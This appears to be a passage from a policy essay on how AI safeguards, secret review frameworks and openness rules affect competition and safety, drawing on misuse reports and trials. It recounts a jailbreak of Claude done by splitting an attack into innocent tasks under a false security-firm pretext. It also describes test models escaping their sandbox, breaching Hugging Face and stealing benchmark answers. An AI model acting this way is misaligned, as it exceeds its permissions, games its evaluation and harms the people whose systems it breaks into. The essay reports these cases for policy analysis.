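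Secrecy could harm even the laboratories that the framework exempts, partly because the exemption may not last. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nvidia, whose chief executive had met the president the week before, will probably hear about a change early, but a university group planning next year's model may not. Small developers of closed models are worse off, because they have no exemption and can't check whether the classified test covers them.

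Small customers may lose the most. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government described 28 of its records as emails and letters to AI laboratories about trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government drew these partners from customer lists that it treats as confidential. A security start-up that isn't a customer of a leading laboratory would therefore have little chance of getting early access, whatever its skills.

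The White House had not published the framework by early November. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under freedom-of-information law in August and sued on 1 September, complaining that the executive branch was choosing who gets access without outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework.

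The best argument for keeping the framework for reviewing AI models secret is that publishing it would show attackers which abilities the government checks. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* presents this argument and responds that officials could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. That seems right. Publishing those details would weaken security only slightly and would remove most of the large companies' advantage.

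### Appeals and shared credentials

Published criteria help small applicants only if someone can correct a reviewer who misapplies them. Anthropic publishes its criteria for access to restricted models but offers no appeal outside the company. A large customer can probably phone its account manager, so a right to appeal would help small customers most.

Appeals needn't be expensive. If a provider refused 2,000 applicants a year, a quarter appealed and each appeal took three hours at $75 an hour, the total would be $112,500. That is trivial for OpenAI but a real cost for a small provider, so a legal right of appeal should have its own size threshold. An outside panel would also have to see some evidence the provider would rather keep secret, such as how it detected a suspicious account.

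An independent credential that every provider accepts would avoid the conflict of interest that Apple has in app review. It would also save applicants time and spare new providers the cost of vetting. A security tester who spends six hours on each application would need 30 hours to apply to five providers' programmes, but only six to apply for one credential that all five accept.

The drawback is that one decision then counts everywhere:

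| | Five separate checks | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five providers shut out an honest applicant, if each check wrongly refuses 20% | 0.03% | 20% |
| Chance that an impostor gets in somewhere, if each check wrongly admits 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Number of providers that a successful impostor can use | Usually one | Five |

The separate checks in the example are independent, but real ones wouldn't be, because providers look at much the same documents. Even so, a shared credential needs a good appeal process more than separate checks do, and a quick way to revoke it if someone misuses it. Providers should also remain free to admit applicants the verifier refused.

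The same idea could reduce developers' paperwork. California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to their own, so that meeting the federal standard satisfies the state's. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. If every state accepted the same audit, the smallest companies that need one would save the most. But large companies would probably provide most of such a body's funding and could influence its standards.

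### Free safety tools and public computing power

Shared tools lower the fixed cost of safeguards. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, provides free software for detecting and reviewing harmful content. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier released in October 2025. A company writes its own policy in plain language, and the classifier checks each message against it. Meta's Llama Guard models also classify messages, but for a more fixed set of harms.

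A start-up that builds its own classifier might spend $600,000 on engineers before serving its first customer. If it uses a free classifier instead, its main cost is computing power, which grows with its traffic.

Attackers can download the same classifier, however, and reword a request offline until it passes. If many small providers relied on it without other checks, one successful wording might work on all of them. Small providers also still need staff to review doubtful cases, and a user who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the classifier out. Still, a small provider is safer with a shared filter than with none, and large companies lose little by sharing.

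Public computing power addresses the cost of training, a much larger barrier than any safeguard. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and New York's law exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost four months for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody else could use it during that time. It could support hundreds of university projects, but not a new rival to OpenAI. Officials would also have to choose the users, and giving priority to applicants with long track records would favour established groups.

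### Requiring openness

Governments could also require large developers to open up their models. Xu, Wang and colleagues analyse this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, where openness ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. Their model has three companies: an established developer, a newcomer with a competing AI model, and a customer that adapts one of the two for its own product, such as a customer-service tool. It runs as follows:

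1. The established developer sets a fee and decides how open to be.
2. The customer adapts the developer's AI model. Openness makes this cheaper, and the customer learns how that particular model behaves.
3. The newcomer arrives. The customer's experience favours staying, but whatever the established developer published also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt.
4. The customer stays or switches.

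The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer's experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but holds back information to make leaving harder. If it is worth a lot, the developer charges a low fee and opens up somewhat more, because a customer who uses the product heavily will want to stay.

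A rule that requires full openness undermines the last strategy because the developer can no longer keep the customer. With no reason to offer the low fee, the developer raises it. The customer may then adapt less at first, despite having better information. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if this early loss exceeds the later gain from a cheaper switch.

In the trap, the mandate reduces the total benefit to society, but it also reduces entrenchment because the newcomer wins the customer. Outside the trap, the mandate leaves society at least as well off as before.

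Subsidizing the customer's use of AI can also backfire. If the established developer would otherwise have charged the low fee, the subsidy can lead it to publish less and raise the fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before. Society is then worse off even before counting the public money spent.

The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them when they switch. A customer-service company might keep its test questions, its records of good and bad answers and its instructions in a form that any AI model can use. Governments could encourage this through common formats and a right to export usage records. This would be cheaper than forcing developers to open their models and, unlike publishing weights, would leave API safeguards in place. Contract terms that stop customers from training competing models on a provider's answers limit this portability,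 because those answers are part of what a customer would want to take.

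## How much safety the safeguards buy

A safeguard that helps the largest providers may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. One simple estimate of the harm it prevents is

H × g × d × (1 − r).

H is the harm people would do with AI if nobody tried to stop them, and g is the share of that harm that passes through a guarded channel, such as a closed model's API. Within that channel, d is the share of harm that the safeguard deters or blocks, and r is the share of the deterred or blocked harm that happens anyway because people switch to another model.

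For illustration, if H is 100, g is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the safeguard deters 30 units of harm. If 70% of the people it deters switch to another model and carry on, it prevents 9 units. If only 20% switch, it prevents 24. The safeguard costs small firms the same in both cases but prevents nearly three times as much harm in the second.

The formula leaves out the possibility that people who switch do less damage with a weaker model. If 70% switch but the weaker model halves the harm they can do, the safeguard prevents 19.5 units of harm instead of 9. The formula also leaves out defenders whom safeguards block by mistake. The harm they would have prevented must be subtracted from the total.

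The diversion term links safety to competition. A safeguard at one company's API can prevent a lot of harm only when customers have no good substitute, which is also when it can give the company a lot of power over them. Restricting open-weight models would remove the main alternative, making API safeguards more effective but reducing competition.

### What providers catch

The best-documented case of detected misuse began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users were almost certainly a Chinese state-sponsored group. They built a system that used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. To get past Claude's training, they split the attack into small, innocent-looking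 tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm running defensive tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. By then the group had broken into a few of the 30. The safeguards ended the campaign but didn't prevent it, and nobody knows how many more targets the group would otherwise have broken into.

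Counts of banned accounts don't measure d either. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That could be nine-tenths of the attackers on its platform or one-tenth, because the company can't count the ones it missed.

Detection can also come late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware automatically whenever a security product recognised it. The group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components before Anthropic disrupted it.

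Some evidence suggests that stricter controls work better. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and all the other misuse it found involved weaker Claude models. This is limited evidence, since Fable 5 went on sale only in June and the weaker models were evidently good enough for many attackers. The failure of one Russian-speaking criminal group is stronger evidence. The group stole API keys from an AI vendor and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but none of the more than a dozen ways it tried to reach an unreleased Claude model worked.

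Identity checks are especially vulnerable to stolen keys. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media using other customers' keys, and criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks. An identity check on such an account verifies only the victim, so it adds almost nothing against this kind of attacker. Software that scans requests may still catch the attack, because the requests still reach the provider, and scanning burdens small customers less than identity checks do.

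Attackers who use stolen access at least stay inside the guarded channel. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on commercial APIs whose protections its operators had bypassed. So g may be higher for ordinary criminals than such advertising suggests. It is probably lower for governments, which can afford to run open-weight models on their own machines.

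### Where deterred users go

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also found that the user's wider operations ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally.

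The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it achieved little. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The platforms' enforcement probably mattered more than the refusal.

One case can't show how common diversion is. OpenAI learned of this one only because the user came back. When a refused user doesn't return, the provider can't tell whether they gave up or switched to another model.

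Many attackers evidently use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, found this increasingly often. One group that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it what DeepSeek could automate. OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given attackers abilities they couldn't get from public sources, so blocking the attackers would have prevented little harm at that time. That finding predates the large improvements in models' hacking skill in 2026.

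For hacking, the value of r depends on how good the alternatives are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the open-weight model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. That gap agrees with AISI's lower estimate of the lag. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11.

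Kimi K3 did better, but UK AISI and CAISI judged it significantly below the newest closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The steps aren't equally hard, and an attack that stalls halfway may be worth nothing to the attacker. So in mid-2026 an attacker who had to stop using the strongest closed models lost a good deal of capability.

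An attacker with simpler needs loses almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, and saves money. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Nearly all attackers who are blocked from writing phishing emails therefore probably switch, but far fewer of those attempting the most difficult attacks do so until open-weight models catch up a few months later.

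### Flaws found and fixed

A delay of a few months improves safety only if defenders use the time. Once they fix a flaw, nobody can exploit it with any model, so the fix lowers H itself. An attacker can look for another flaw, but each fix leaves fewer to find.

Approved users of Claude Mythos Preview found a great many. After a month, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. It also gave figures for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The number fixed varied enormously:

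| Programme | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Who makes the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's test of Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Mozilla |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, up to September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 or 421 | Mostly volunteer maintainers |
| Claude Security with the public model Opus 4.7, first three weeks | Not stated | Over 2,100 | Enterprise customers |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, since March 2026 | Not stated | Over 70,000 | Its users |

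The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, published by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. By either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a known fix. Claude also seems to exaggerate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

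VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to question a competitor's numbers, but others had doubts too. The security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The low figure seems to cover only Anthropic's open-source scan, whose total was 23,019 in May, and not the partners' fixes to their own code, so it understates what the approved list achieved.

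Most of the findings in the open-source scan are probably genuine. By May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws. Too few people are available to verify and repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

OpenAI's 70,000 fixes include minor flaws, so they aren't directly comparable with Mozilla's 271. Still, the table suggests that a lot of the defensive benefit comes from giving a good model, not necessarily the most restricted one, to people who can change the code. The short list also kept Mythos away from attackers while the partners worked. Paying open-source maintainers to write patches would add to the safety gained during that delay without favouring any model provider.

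### Help with biology

Blocking a dangerous request prevents harm only if the answer would have helped the user cause it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

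The trial is reassuring about those models but can't settle the question. If the novices were split evenly and half of those without AI succeeded, the group with AI would have needed a success rate about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

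In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and that its latest models restrict such work more tightly, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Anthropic's statement doesn't show how close anyone came to a weapon. But a safeguard against a rare disaster can be worthwhile even if it almost never prevents one. If blocking these requests cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it would save 50 lives a year on average. No laboratory trial of this size could detect such a change.

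### What labels change

Provenance labels don't prevent anyone from making a fake, so they help only if viewers see them and change their minds. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false.

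Labels seem to do even less against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans a message arguing for a policy. People who were told that AI had written it moved towards its position about as much as people who weren't.

Both experiments used text, while California's law covers images, video and audio, where a label might matter more because people tend to treat a photograph as evidence. But the results suggest that labels lower trust in AI content generally without helping people much to tell true from false. An illustrator who leaves the mark in place loses some of that trust, while a propagandist can avoid the loss by removing the mark.

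OpenAI's evidence on propaganda also suggests that labels have a limited role. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the main difference was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Removing fake accounts can therefore reduce the harm more than labeling posts can, whichever model wrote them. Provenance data may still help investigators trace where a fake came from.

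### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a safeguard blocked a defender during an attack by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers.

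The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a server that fetched software packages. The breach then went roughly like this:

1. The models found an unknown flaw in the package server and used it to work their way to the internet.
2. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might hold the benchmark's answers.
3. They used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines.
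4. Over a weekend they collected passwords and keys, moved through several internal systems and took test answers from the company's main database.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. To find out what the intruder had done, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords to an outside provider.

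Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, calls it ironic that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese one. Five US senators raised the same point in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), warning that unpredictable restrictions, including the June order against Anthropic's models, could push customers towards Chinese suppliers. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after that order, though this reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. ORF Middle East goes further, arguing that restrictions have moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks. The American models' lead on cyber tests is evidence against the claim that the frontier has moved.

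Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, writing that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That advice suits a company with its own powerful hardware, but in an emergency, a clinic or a small software firm would have to rent the machines and find someone who could run the model.

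The breach shows that open-weight models affect the value of safeguards in two opposite ways. Attackers can switch to them, which raises r, but so can wrongly blocked defenders, which makes false positives less harmful. If a rule had removed GLM-5.2 from the market, the filters that blocked Hugging Face would have done much more damage.

Lists of approved users could solve the same problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, but only after the breach. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for incident response within two days, about as long as the intruder spent moving through Hugging Face's systems. Defenders therefore need approval before an attack, and small firms are the least likely to have thought of applying. During the June shutdown, security leaders argued more broadly that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security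 leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

### Is a concentrated frontier safer?

Some critics think that concentration is itself dangerous. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* compares AI safety to aviation and medicine, which became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If the best researchers can study frontier models only by joining a few companies, fewer of them will find the flaws. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, which Anthropic dropped after researchers objected. This supports his argument, since outsiders corrected the mistake, but it also shows that a company can respond to outside criticism without giving up control of its models.

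Concentration also means one failure affects more people. Anthropic is the leading API seller, so when it had to withdraw its strongest models in June, a large part of the market lost them at once. Similar filters at several providers have much the same effect. Hugging Face's staff could have tried every major American API and met the same refusal each time.

The opposite argument is that fewer frontier developers are easier to oversee. After the breach, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it. Few organisations can do this work, and they could not do it for 30 laboratories at once. More developers also means more chances of a serious accident. If each developer has a 5% chance of one in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

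Supporters of open models accept part of this argument. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) concedes that closed access measurably lowers some risks, because companies can watch for misuse, prevent harmful modification and suspend users. But it argues that others can prevent harm too. Banks, for example, can block fraudulent payments, and suppliers can control weapon ingredients. It therefore proposes testing models before release and sharing the results with government institutes, instead of keeping the strongest models closed by default.

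The other benefit of having few developers is that they may feel less pressure to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a transformative AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More hostility between the teams can also raise the risk.

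This argument is sound, but it gives little support to safeguards that burden small firms. The pressure to hurry comes from rivals who might win. Removing a hundred small app makers, or a university group that publishes a modest open-weight model, would not change the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That race is intense even though they take nearly all business API spending. Slowing a close follower such as Moonshot might relieve the pressure slightly, because its releases shorten the time in which the leaders can charge high prices.

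The number of accidents doesn't depend only on the number of developers. Ten laboratories with weak models could have more accidents than three with strong ones and still do less damage. The Hugging Face breach came from one of the largest companies, and one of the models involved was more capable than anything the company had released.

Overseeing a few very large companies is also difficult because a regulator can suspend a small provider without much disruption but will hesitate to suspend one that hospitals, banks and its own agencies rely on. The threat of suspension becomes less credible as a provider's market share grows.
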